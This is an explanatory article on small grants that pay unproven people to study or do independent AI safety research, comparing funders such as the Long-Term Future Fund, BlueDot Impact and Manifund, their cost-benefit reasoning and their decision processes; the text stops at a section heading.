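# Small grants for self-study and independent AI safety research by people without a track record

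## What these grants are and who makes them

AI safety research is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them from causing harm on a large scale. Much of it is technical, such as looking inside neural networks to see how they arrive at their answers (interpretability) or testing whether a model will deceive the people who run it. A neighbouring field, AI governance, studies the laws, standards and company rules that might keep the technology under control. Since 2019 a small group of charitable funders, led for most of that time by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), has paid people with little or no track record to enter these fields. A track record here means past work in the field that an outsider can inspect, such as papers, code or posts. A grant usually covers a few months of living costs while the recipient studies or attempts some research, with no employer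 and often no university affiliation.

When funders pay the living costs of someone they barely know based on an application, three questions arise. How do they choose recipients with so little evidence? Can a few paid months reveal who deserves further support? And what can funders learn from recipients' later careers, given that some recipients would have reached the same place without the money?

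### Why newcomers start without a supervisor or a paper

In older sciences, a beginner joins a laboratory, where a supervisor picks a manageable problem, catches early mistakes and helps the student to a first publication. AI safety has had few such places, and the people who could supervise are busy. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, a research programme for beginners, wrote in a funding application included in EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), an LTFF grant report, that one-to-one mentoring demanded a lot from experts and that existing internships had limited capacity and were concentrated in the United States. They proposed to put 25 to 30 people into teams instead.

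More places have opened since then. The best known is MATS, which pairs promising researchers with established mentors for a couple of months. Several of the LTFF's stipends in 2022 went to people who had just finished MATS and wanted another six months to continue the work they had begun there.

Applicants include people with careers in other fields as well as students. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave examples of people it hoped to hear from on its programme page, *Career development and transition funding*: a recent physics PhD planning six months of self-guided machine learning, a software engineer who wants security qualifications, a management consultant, and a professor on sabbatical. Any of them might have an impressive CV without having written anything about AI safety, so an evaluator has to guess how well their ability in another field will carry over.

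Time is also a problem. Employers want to see relevant work before they hire, and producing it can take months that someone with a full-time job in another industry doesn't have. The grants are meant to give people that time.

### Three kinds of grant

An **upskilling grant** is money for living costs, courses or tutoring while a person studies towards AI safety work. The LTFF made its first in spring 2019, when it gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study before a PhD in machine learning. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) reproduces the plan, which included two standard textbooks, writing well-known reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch, a reading group at the Montreal AI institute Mila, and a public index of AI safety papers.

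Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who evaluated the application and recommended the grant, argued that time for self-study matters most for people on a conventional academic path, which could otherwise push them straight into making AI more capable. He thought making AI more capable was generally harmful. He also said this was the recommendation he felt least confident about that round. He didn't know Lummis well and hadn't had time to look into the references, but it was the smallest grant of the round, so he was comfortable with less checking.

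An **independent research grant** is a stipend for a research project done outside any employer or university. The same 2019 round included several, each for $30,000. One recipient had spent a summer at a complex-systems institute and six months at a hardware start-up. Another had left university and run engineering at a software company. The fund arranged for researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, to assess both recipients' results.

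A later example is the $25,000 that Joseph Bloom received in July 2023 through Manifund, a website where people publicly post funding proposals. Bloom had already worked independently for six months, and the money paid for six more, during which he released a software library for interpretability research. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), which was written to raise money, presents this grant as one of the programme's best results, so it illustrates the type but doesn't show how the average grant turns out.

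A **career transition grant** funds a period of moving into a new field, usually full-time. Its purpose is to help the recipient get a new job or a lasting independent role, and study or research is one way of getting there. In September 2025, for example, Joel Becker, a Manifund grantmaker, gave $32,000 for a three-month transition into AI safety research and software engineering.

These categories overlap. In November 2022, the LTFF gave one applicant $65,000 to spend six months working through a published curriculum and completing a project, with the aim of moving into technical AI safety. That grant covered upskilling, research and career transition. Funders also file similar grants under different names, which makes it hard to count each kind.

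### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The LTFF began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. It used donations from the public to fund work on risks to humanity's long-term future, which came to mean mostly AI. At first, only a small part of the money went to individual learners. The spring 2019 round distributed $875,150 among 21 recipients, and Lummis's $10,000 was just over one per cent of it. The August round paid out $415,697, including a second $10,000 upskilling grant, for machine learning, and $23,000 for a year of building skills in programming, neuroscience and game theory.

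Applications to the fund rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The fund also made many more study grants in 2022, and their sizes varied more widely. That summer, it gave one person $1,000 for three months of upskilling and another $110,000 for a year.

Money ran short after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to this kind of work, collapsed in November 2022. The LTFF responded by raising its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a fund will make a grant. By the managers' ratings, the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. Even so, by July 2023 the fund held just under $1 million, about one month's spending at its recent rate. It had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the higher bar, so some people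 the managers wanted to fund were waiting for donations.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the LTFF's giving at $5–6 million a year through 2024, across 100 to 200 grants annually. For 2025, the public database shows 20 grants totalling $1.2 million. The fund had therefore shrunk sharply well before August 2026, when its managers announced that it would close, citing, among other reasons, legal difficulties with grants to individuals. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) also notes that few others made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several funders ran high-volume programmes, including career transition grants. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

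The LTFF made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totalling just under $35 million (Lundin, 2026, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). The average grant was about $43,000, but this is a poor guide to what a single learner received, because the total also includes grants to organisations, conferences and doctoral students. In the spring 2019 round, for example, one training organisation received $150,000.

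### Who pays now

Most applicants of this kind now go to BlueDot Impact, which started in 2022 as a provider of AI safety courses. It keeps running totals on two pages, *Rapid Grants* and *Career Transition Grants*. The total for Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, comes from *Support for Career Development and Transitions* by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who are Coefficient's main backers. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists each grant made by the experts to whom Manifund gives budgets.

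| Programme | Size of a grant | Awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | $4.3 million in 1,362 grants | about $3,200 |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | $5.3 million in 84 grants | about $63,000 |
| Coefficient Giving career funding (closed September 2026) | varied with the plan | $7.5 million, 2022 to mid-2025 | – |
| Manifund regranting, since 2023 | mostly $5,000–$50,000 | $5.1 million in 331 grants | about $15,000 |
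| Transformative AI Fund | usually under $150,000 | none public by November 2026 | – |

The two BlueDot programmes are very different. An average Rapid Grant would cover about a month's living costs in London or San Francisco, and probably less. It can't fund half a year of full-time study there, and much of the money was never meant for that. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes the first 77 grants, about $650 each, as mostly paying for computing power and access to AI models for people running small experiments. BlueDot later widened the scope and raised the ceiling, first to $10,000 and then to $20,000. The programme now covers living costs and time to learn, but also travel, meetups and work on biosecurity, so treating the 1,362 grants as 1,362 people studying AI safety would greatly overstate the number.

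The career transition grants are closer to the classic case. They require a full-time commitment, and BlueDot generally won't use them to pay for a master's degree or a PhD. They make up about 6% of the grants in the two programmes but 55% of the money. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists two other programmes, one for new organisations ($1.5 million in 19 grants) and one for journalists and other media work ($803,000 in 11 grants).

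Nearly all of these grants are recent. When Manifund checked on 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants, excluding those to new organisations, and only 27 were from before 2026. It is too early to see more than the first signs of how these grants affect people's careers.

Coefficient Giving's programme paid for graduate degrees and unpaid internships as well as independent study, so self-study accounts for only some of the $7.5 million. Even the full sum is small next to the $351 million that Coefficient says it committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 alone. In May 2026 Coefficient began to evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot, and on 4 September it closed the programme and handed the work to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. It had already given BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years. Coefficient therefore still funds a good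 part of this work, but BlueDot now chooses who receives the grants.

Two of the main places where an unproven individual could apply, the LTFF and Coefficient's career programme, thus closed within about a month of each other. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, only partly fills the gap. It started with about $1 million and takes applications from individuals at any time. But Lundin, who runs it, argues that the field already has plenty of support for developing people, including upskilling grants, and much less for starting organisations, so the fund will presumably spend most of its money on founders. It has promised a first report on its grants before the end of 2026.

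Manifund instead gives each regrantor a budget, $100,000 or more according to Manifund (2025), to spend without asking a committee. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* names career transitions and independent researchers among the best uses of such money, because ordinary charitable channels handle them badly. But they are a small part of what regrantors have funded. Between April 2025 and June 2026, regrantors gave away about $2 million, and the only two grants with "career" in the title totalled $70,000. Some other grants paid individuals to do research. The largest sum, $365,000, went to Forethought, an established research organisation.

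A few newer or smaller sources also fund individuals. The investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin in September 2026, with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. It accepts people at any career stage. Halcyon Futures mainly helps new organisations get started, but it also offers career transition grants of up to $500,000 and says it has supported 200 transitions. grantmaking.ai, a new project housed at Manifund, gave out $1 million in summer 2026. It received 581 applications and funded 33 projects, at about $30,000 each.

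## When a small grant to an unproven person is worth its cost

A funder who pays an unproven person's living costs should expect to lose the money fairly often. The grant can still be a good use of it if the successes are valuable enough. Written as a calculation, a grant is worth making when

**p × d × V > c + e**

Here p is the chance that the recipient goes on to do valuable work, d is the share of that success due to the grant, V is the value of the work, c is the size of the grant and e is the cost of evaluating it. To be comparable with the costs, V is measured as the amount of money the funder would have to spend on its next-best option to do as much good.

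### Which terms a funder can estimate

A funder knows only the grant's cost, c, exactly. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was $34,600 in the year to March 2023, according to its August 2023 post *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which told donors what extra money would buy.

Staff time gives a rough figure for e. In a reply on *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), one fund manager said the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time grantmaker costs $150,000 a year (an assumed figure), that is $900 a grant. The $900 also has to cover reading rejected applications. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, reporting on the fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, put the acceptance rate at 37.4%, or about 2.7 applications for every grant. The LTFF also had unusually few staff for the number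 of grants it made. The same manager guessed that one team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight staff. That is nearly $3,000 a grant at the same assumed salary, though Open Philanthropy's grants were generally much larger.

A funder can estimate p after making grants by tracking recipients and counting how many end up doing useful work in the field. Before making a grant, the funder has to judge p with very little evidence about the applicant.

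The term d is harder to estimate because it depends on what the recipient would have done without the grant, which nobody can observe. In February 2023, a few months before Manifund funded Joseph Bloom, the LTFF gave him $50,000 for six months of interpretability research. Thomas Larsen, the fund manager who evaluated the application, wrote that without the grant Bloom would look for money elsewhere and, if that failed, try for an engineering job at an AI safety organisation. Larsen thought a job would generally be more productive than working alone and encouraged Bloom to apply for some. But he thought the jobs were so competitive that Bloom probably wouldn't get one, and in that case the grant looked well worth making. This is a sensible way to think about d, but measuring it requires a comparison with similar people who weren't funded.

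V is mostly guesswork. Someone in Zhang's thread asked how much money, donated in 2028, would be worth as much as a researcher's labour. One manager offered a "wild guess" of $500,000 to $10 million. Another started from the cost of funding an alignment researcher who is only just worth funding, about $100,000 a year. At a 10% annual return, $1 million would pay for that indefinitely, and $1 million in 2023 becomes $1.6 million by 2028, so this manager valued such a person's labour at $1–2 million. The same manager thought a decent number of people might be worth ten times that, and a rare few a hundred times.

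The manager noted a problem with the second calculation. The $1 million is what the researcher costs, and if a career's work is worth $1 million but takes $1 million in salary, the net gain is zero. A small grant only gets a person started, and other funders or employers will pay for the decades that follow. V should therefore be what is left after those later salaries, which is close to nothing for a researcher right at the margin. The grants have to justify their cost through people who turn out well above the margin. The manager similarly said that for many recipients the main expected benefit was the chance that they would prove surprisingly good at research, rather than anything they did during the grant.

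### A hundred grants of $30,000

Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $30,000 and spends $1,000 evaluating each one, for a total of $3.1 million. Twenty recipients enter the field. If ten of them would have entered anyway, the fund has added ten researchers at $310,000 each. If fifteen would have entered anyway, it has added five at $620,000 each.

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the cost per added researcher depends on d. In both cases the fund can point to the same twenty people with the same jobs and papers, but in one case each added researcher costs twice as much. With less optimistic assumptions, the grants soon stop being worth their cost. If five recipients enter the field and four would have done so anyway, the one added researcher costs $3.1 million, which is more than the manager's $1–2 million even before subtracting later salaries.

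Multiplying an average d by an average V can also overstate a portfolio's value, because the strongest applicants are presumably the most likely to find a job, a mentor or another funder by themselves. If the one outstanding researcher among the twenty would have entered the field anyway, the fund can take credit for little of the value that its list of successes seems to show.

The better bets are people with a high d and a low c. One LTFF manager wanted more applications from outside the English-speaking world and Western Europe, partly because living costs there are often lower and there may be more untapped talent. The manager said the fund had made few grants in developing countries because it had received few relevant applications from them.

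The formula also leaves out what the funder learns. The ARM Fund shares some managers with the LTFF, and its *Our grantmaking process* counts information as a benefit in its own right. Its example is the LTFF's early support for Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Other funders doubted that this kind of communication was useful, and the first grant was partly a way to find out. A grant to an unproven person can also provide information, and a funder who pays in stages can get it without risking the whole sum.

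V can also be negative. The ARM Fund points out that a venture capitalist's failed investment is worth zero at worst, but a bad grant can do harm. It worries especially about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe. If someone uses a $30,000 grant to learn machine learning and then takes a job making AI more powerful, the loss might be much larger than the grant.

### Why evaluation dominates the smallest grants

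If evaluating a grant costs $1,000, evaluation is about 3% of the total cost of a $30,000 grant and half the total cost of a $1,000 grant. BlueDot's first 77 Rapid Grants averaged about $650, so evaluating each one at that price would have cost more than the grants themselves.

Checking an application also saves less money when the grant is small. Spending an extra $1,000 to check each application for a $30,000 grant pays for itself if it stops one worthless grant in thirty. Spending that much on each application for a $1,000 grant could only break even if every application were worthless. So a funder who wants to make very small grants has to decide in minutes, or by a simple rule, and accept more mistakes.

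That may still be a good trade. With d at 0.5 and V at $1 million, a $30,000 grant with $1,000 of evaluation needs a success rate of 6.2%, while a $1,000 grant with the same evaluation needs only 0.4%. But d should probably be lower for the $1,000 grant, because that amount usually can't decide whether someone leaves a job, as six months' rent and food can.

Fixed costs help explain why large foundations leave small grants to others. Lundin argues that institutional funders operate at a scale where evaluating small grants is rarely practical. Even at the LTFF, which was built for small grants, some took far more effort than their size suggested. EA Funds lists grants to individuals among the legally complex kinds, many of which "took disproportionate time". The $1,000 average for e therefore includes some expensive cases.

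### Hits-based giving, and what a high failure rate can prove

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made the general case for backing long shots, an approach it called hits-based giving. A $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths and a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 have the same expected value, so a funder who wants to do the most good should be indifferent between them. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It suspected that the best philanthropy resembles venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for the projects that fail. In the extreme version of this pattern, which statisticians call a power law, the largest outcomes are so much larger than the typical one that they account for most of the total.

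Its evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many credit with saving a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. According to a footnote, such a list might suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody had counted the failed projects behind each success, but only a handful of prominent philanthropists had cared about these issues, so the pool of possible failures wasn't huge.

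Lundin expects the same pattern from the Transformative AI Fund's early-stage grants, with most returning little or nothing and an occasional large success justifying the cost of the whole portfolio.

Small grants to individuals can be worth their cost under the right assumptions. Suppose that nine of the ten added researchers in the example above each produce work worth $1 million and cost $1 million in later salary, so they add no net value. The tenth produces work worth $10 million for the same salary. The net gain of $9 million from that one grant is almost three times what the fund spent on all hundred grants.

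But this makes the strategy very hard to check. When most grants come to nothing, the funder can correctly reply that hits-based giving predicts this, but funding the wrong people would also produce a high failure rate, so the failures aren't evidence of good judgement. Suppose one grant in 100 is a hit at a sound fund and one in 500 at a poor one, which gives failure rates of 99% and 99.8%. After 100 grants, the sound fund has a 37% chance of having no hits and the poor fund an 82% chance, so even 100 failures in a row are only weak evidence against a fund.

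Hits are more informative than failures if there are enough grants. Over 820 grants, roughly the LTFF's lifetime total, the sound fund would produce about eight hits on average and the poor one fewer than two. An outsider could tell the two funds apart if people agreed on what counted as a hit and knew which hits the grants had caused.

Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, made a similar point soon after Open Philanthropy's essay. If funders select poorly, hits-based giving becomes "random giving" and does as well as the average project in the area, and a few famous successes don't rule this out. Wildeford offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, for a study that would compare the successes with total spending. One version would have taken the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, found their largest successes, and divided the benefits by everything the foundations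 had spent. A volunteer started on it, but the project stopped in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that did exist typically began after 2000.

Open Philanthropy's essay on hits-based giving describes an ideal grant in which a trusted specialist with deep knowledge of the area backs someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate, having already thought through how it could fail. Open Philanthropy never meant hits-based giving to justify funding anything with a large enough upside. The specialist's preparation takes far more than $1,000 worth of anyone's time. A fund manager who spends a few hours on a stranger's application is also counting on a few large successes to make up for many failures, but with much less of the knowledge that is supposed to make the bet a good one.

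*Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current version of the argument, is more cautious. The funder suspects that its models and intuitions err towards optimism more often than pessimism, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants even when a riskier one looks better on paper. It wants clear goals and outputs that someone outside the project can find and assess. It also looks for strong track records, because past performance has consistently predicted results. These preferences don't rule out a grant to a beginner, but they put the beginner at a disadvantage. More usefully, Coefficient Giving has its staff forecast the odds of success and track the forecasts over time, which can show that a grantmaker's judgement is bad in a way that a failure rate can't.

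### Comparing each grant with a "breakeven" grant

Hardly anyone at the LTFF worked through a calculation like the one above for each application. One manager guessed that the fund made explicit estimates for 5–20% of grants. Another had made rough estimates for whole classes of grant, such as those to independent researchers, and then used rules of thumb for individual cases. Zhang wrote that competent funders would have detailed estimates of the value of different grants and careful reviews afterwards, "but we aren't very competent".

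A third manager described a shortcut, which is to compare each application with a "breakeven" grant, one that is only just worth making. If the breakeven grant costs $30,000 and an applicant wants $90,000, the manager asks whether the world would be better off with this grant or with three more like the breakeven one. If the applicant wants $45,000, the manager compares two such grants with three breakeven ones, to keep the numbers whole.

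This method is attractive because it doesn't require an estimate of V. If both applicants hope to become alignment researchers, the manager only has to judge which package is more likely to produce good ones, not what a researcher is worth in dollars. The method also accounts for price, since an applicant who asks for three times as much has to be three times as promising. Its weakness is that it assumes the breakeven grant is worth making. If that grant is a waste of money, a manager could rank every application correctly and still waste the whole budget.

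### What the LTFF would fund at each budget

Which grant counts as breakeven depends on the funding bar. At the LTFF, the manager in charge of an application scored it from −5 to +5, other managers could add scores, and the fund approved it if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August 2023, when money was short.

To show donors what this meant, the managers ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list the fund could go with different budgets. They combined real applications into fictional ones to protect the applicants. The table gives examples of stipends that the fund would add at each budget.

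| Budget for six months | Bar | Stipends the fund could add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | far above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD graduate to study how advanced models fail, $55,000 |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety, $7,500; a year of interpretability research by someone with a machine learning PhD, $120,000 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher, $75,000 |
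| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD graduate, whose earlier upskilling grant had no substantial results, to try a more theoretical area, $85,000 |
| $10 million | below any the fund had used | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a well-known institution, $40,000 |

The ranking is rough because the managers mostly scored applications to decide whether they would clear the bar, so the scores were precise only near it. The Long-Term Future Fund also warned that the final order probably didn't match any one manager's views. Still, the ranking shows the effect of price. The physics student ranks above the master's graduate while asking for a tenth of the money, and at that price could be much less likely to succeed and still be the better grant.

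Zhang also described the typical borderline applicant in 2023 as a late undergraduate or recent graduate of a top university who wants six to twelve months of funding to do independent research, or to take a course and read about global risks before choosing a career. This person shows interest and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. The median application of this kind would have fallen just above the funding bar before November 2022 and slightly below it afterwards.

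So when the bar rose, ordinary newcomers were among the first to lose out. The LTFF had less money, which made each remaining dollar more valuable, so a grant that was worth its cost in June could fail the same test in December. Of the grants made earlier in 2022, 28% fell below the new bar, though their recipients were no less promising than before.

In the autumn of 2024, applicants near the funding threshold looked different again. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, published that November, describes nine fictionalised cases that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, costing from $6,000 to $175,000. In six, the applicants had already published papers. The cheapest was for someone with a full-time industry job and publications at major machine learning venues who wanted to do interpretability research at weekends. Nine cases chosen as illustrations can't establish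 a trend, but a beginner with only enthusiasm and good grades would have struggled to compete with these applicants.

### Would mentored programmes or established researchers do more with the money?

Newcomers are probably more likely to become researchers through a mentored programme than through six months of working alone, and people who have already done good research are a safer bet than either group. On this view, p is higher for both alternatives, so the money should go to them.

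The Long-Term Future Fund's own rankings lend the objection some support. With only $100,000 to spend, the fund would have put $40,000 into a four-month fellowship for a senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, the fund's December 2024 appeal to donors, also concedes that the experience of being a grantee "can often be quite poor", and that mentorship and an organisation around the trainee probably add a lot. The fund had been making fewer career transition grants to people just starting out, and expected that to continue. It preferred successful mid-career people and those who already had some training.

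The Long-Term Future Fund also said that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody else was likely to pay a single person's living costs, and that some talented people don't fit a standard programme. It wanted some researchers to work outside AI companies, which employ much of the field and whose staff may hesitate to criticise them. The fund estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten person-years of such work and training, and compared this with the 200,000 to 250,000 malaria bednets the same sum would deliver.

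This was an appeal for donations, so it unsurprisingly didn't dwell on the alternatives, but its point about gaps is sound when applied to d. MATS has generally had many more qualified applicants than places, and more money doesn't quickly produce more mentors. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, observed that an established group with flexible money can ask donors to pay for its most attractive project and then spend what it saves on a less attractive one. Partly for this reason, he treated one workshop grant to a company as a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been. An established researcher may have a high p but a low d, because someone else would have paid.

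Programmes and individual grants also complement each other. More than two-thirds of a MATS cohort usually applied to the LTFF for money to continue, and many of those applications were competitive. These applicants had worked under a mentor and had results to show, which raises p. Without a stipend, many would have had to stop and look for a job. According to the fund, they were a better use of its money than complete beginners.

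The argument from gaps has weakened since 2024. BlueDot now pays for many career transitions, so other funders can no longer assume that similar applicants would otherwise go unfunded. Another funder's d is lower for anyone BlueDot would have supported, and its best remaining prospects are people BlueDot would turn down by mistake.

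## Who makes the decisions, and how quickly

A funder that spends about $1,000 on evaluating each grant gets a few hours of someone's time. Funders find that time in different ways, and applicants' waits vary as a result. The LTFF relied on people with other jobs, mostly researchers and heads of organisations. The Transformative AI Fund has hired full-time staff instead, and BlueDot runs a fast process alongside its courses. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in the summer of 2026, pays outside evaluators to advise several donors at once.

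| Programme | Who decides | Wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | part-time fund managers | median 29 days |
| Coefficient Giving career funding (closed) | staff, sometimes with outside advisers | target of six weeks |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | staff | about 5 days |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | staff, sometimes with outside experts | about 2 weeks |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | donors, advised by paid evaluators | two months after the deadline |
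| Transformative AI Fund | full-time team | no figure yet |

All of these are quick for philanthropy. Lightcone Commons says the average charitable application takes six months or more, though it is advertising its own speed.

### Part-time managers at the LTFF

Asya Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, described the fund's workload while preparing to step down as chair. In 2020 the fund had five managers and ran three rounds a year, with around 50 applications in each. Bergal became chair in February 2021 and opened the fund to applications at any time. Bergal thought this was probably a large improvement because it brought in good proposals that other funders had no way of considering. It also created far more work, as applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and the number of grants rose from 34 to 263.

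Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. With the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, the fund had about three hours for each application, including any calls, references and correspondence. Those hours were also unreliable, because the managers had no boss at the fund and had main jobs to attend to. Under the old system they could plan for three busy periods a year, but with rolling applications they constantly faced separate deadlines. Then FTX collapsed, which brought in more applications, made each decision harder and left at least one manager overwhelmed with the aftermath.

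The median wait was 29 days, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days because a small number of applications took a very long time. The median may also include many desk rejections, which a manager made on first reading without a full evaluation. If those went out quickly, applicants with a serious chance typically waited longer than 29 days.

Overloaded funds often don't reply to applicants. When the LTFF ran short of money and put grants on hold in 2023, at least one applicant who suspected they were affected hadn't heard about the policy. Another, who had applied at the end of April, wrote publicly that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply. The fund apologised and said it had missed the emails. It also changed its application form to warn people that it might not meet their deadlines and to advise them to apply elsewhere too.

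The backlog affected the decisions as well as the waiting times. By 2023 most applications got a close look from only one manager, with Bergal as a second reader, and the managers rarely discussed grants with each other. Bergal thought the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". Outsiders also saw less of the reasoning. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) had already attributed its shorter write-ups to limited manager time, and Bergal later stopped requiring detailed reports so that managers could spend the time on applications.

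The fund had trouble hiring more managers to reduce the delay, especially in technical AI safety, because good candidates preferred to do their own research. Bergal wasn't convinced that they should do otherwise. Lowering the standard for new managers didn't help much either. Less experienced evaluators sometimes wanted to reject an excellent applicant or missed a reason why a grant might do harm. Bergal couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened and so read the whole application again, which added to the delay.

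Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, argued in a comment on Bergal's post that the fund should still hire people with more time and less expertise. Busy managers relied on their personal networks and avoided new organisations with large budgets because these took so long to evaluate. Kagan thought this made the fund more likely to support individuals. If so, the LTFF made some of its small grants to individuals partly because its managers had time to assess them.

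SoGive, a charity research group, had tried something like this in 2022. Junior staff joined calls with applicants and wrote up notes, people with moderate experience reviewed the applications, and senior experts stepped in at key moments. SoGive reported that when a junior person wanted to reject an application, a senior one rarely disagreed. It also gave every applicant feedback. But Caleb Parikh pointed out that SoGive had only about 26 applicants, compared with roughly 1,000 a year at the LTFF, and doubted the method would scale. Joel Becker suggested letting junior staff approve grants alone unless they saw a serious risk of harm. That would save the chair's time, but it relies on junior staff noticing the risks that Bergal said they missed.

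The fund could also have become a collection of independent regrantors, like Manifund. Regrantors choose which grants to make and when, so the job is easier to fit around other work. One LTFF manager became a Manifund regrantor after leaving. But no regrantor has to answer applications from strangers. A commenter who had spoken to someone at Manifund said it was easy to find people who wanted to be regrantors and harder to get them to give out money.

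### Why the LTFF's managers closed it

In the EA Funds announcement, Parikh attributes the closure partly to the arrival of other high-volume funders and partly to the managers having other work they thought was more valuable. Habryka, for instance, was starting Lightcone Commons.

Full-time staff might have kept the fund going, but Parikh worried that full-time grantmaking would harm their judgement. Full-time grantmakers have little contact with technical research or the practical problems of running an organisation. Without years of earlier experience, they rarely understand any area well enough to back a promising idea that others overlook. They also find it hard to change direction when the field changes. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded.

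This argument is stronger for large, unusual grants than for a stipend of a few months. Parikh was considering how to spend billions of dollars well, and he doubted that a lack of evaluation time was the main constraint. He also accepted that small grants like the LTFF's benefit greatly from "focused, dedicated capacity". A fund that must answer 90 learners a month probably needs someone to review applications reliably more than it needs original views about the future of the field.

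Parikh's last reason was that grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics were legally difficult. They made up a meaningful share of the grants that excited him most, but they created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Over the years he began limiting himself to grants the Centre could easily handle. He thought its caution was reasonable, but he didn't want to keep working under it.

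Parikh decided against letting a new team take over the name because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and their successors hadn't earned its reputation. Giving What We Can takes the same view in *Transformative AI Fund*, a page for donors. It had relied on the LTFF for its recommendations after evaluating it in 2023, but it doesn't extend that conclusion to the new fund, which it hasn't yet evaluated.

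### The Transformative AI Fund's full-time team

Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund full-time and, when it launched, was hiring a programme officer who would spend at least 80% of their time on grants. The model was the Animal Welfare Fund, another part of EA Funds. Lundin credits that fund's recent success mainly to its head going full-time and hiring a strong team. This is only one case, and much of the success was in raising money, so it doesn't show that a full-time team chooses better grants or answers applicants sooner.

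Two people would not be a huge increase on the LTFF's 1.5 full-time equivalents, especially since Lundin also has to raise money. But the LTFF split those 1.5 jobs among many people, who each had to track deadlines around other work, while the chair assigned applications and checked the results. Full-time staff can avoid much of this, and when an application goes unanswered, it is clear who was responsible for it.

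The fund hasn't promised a response time, and there is not yet a figure to compare with the LTFF's 29 days. Lundin wanted to wait until the team could commit to one, and warned that the first few months would be slower while it built its processes. The first quarterly report, due before the end of 2026, should include some figures. Lundin asked people to judge the fund by its reports rather than its launch announcement.

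### BlueDot's fast decisions

Applying for a Rapid Grant takes about 15 minutes. BlueDot Impact decides in five days on average, then asks successful applicants to submit a claim and pays them a lump sum after any necessary checks. When the maximum grant was $10,000, BlueDot told applicants it might arrange a quick call about requests above $5,000.

BlueDot made about 1,250 grants across its programmes in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly six every working day. It now makes as many grants in about two months as the LTFF made in a year. BlueDot can work at this pace partly because most Rapid Grants are small, so a mistake costs little. It has also already seen many applicants in its courses, and it says course participants and others active in the field are more likely to succeed.

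A process this fast is unlikely to produce a long queue, so any problems will be harder to see. If the decisions are too shallow, wasted grants will show up only later, and few people will hear about a good applicant whom a funder turned down in five days. BlueDot's page on the programme gives the number of awards but not the number of applications, so it doesn't show how selective the process is.

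BlueDot takes more care over larger grants. The form for its Career Transition Grant takes about 45 minutes to complete. Staff first check whether the applicant has chosen the right programme. If the application is promising, they may then read a work sample, ask a question, consult an expert or contact a reference. They do this only where the result could change the decision, which is a sensible way to ration time. They interview some applicants about whatever is still unclear.

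Coefficient Giving asked for more material at the start, including a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV and any university transcripts. It kept the final decision while the two organisations evaluated applications jointly, until it handed the work to BlueDot. Applicants now apply in one place and will probably hear back sooner, but they no longer get a second opinion. If BlueDot consistently undervalues some kind of applicant, those people can no longer turn to Coefficient's programme instead.

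### The S-Process at Lightcone Commons

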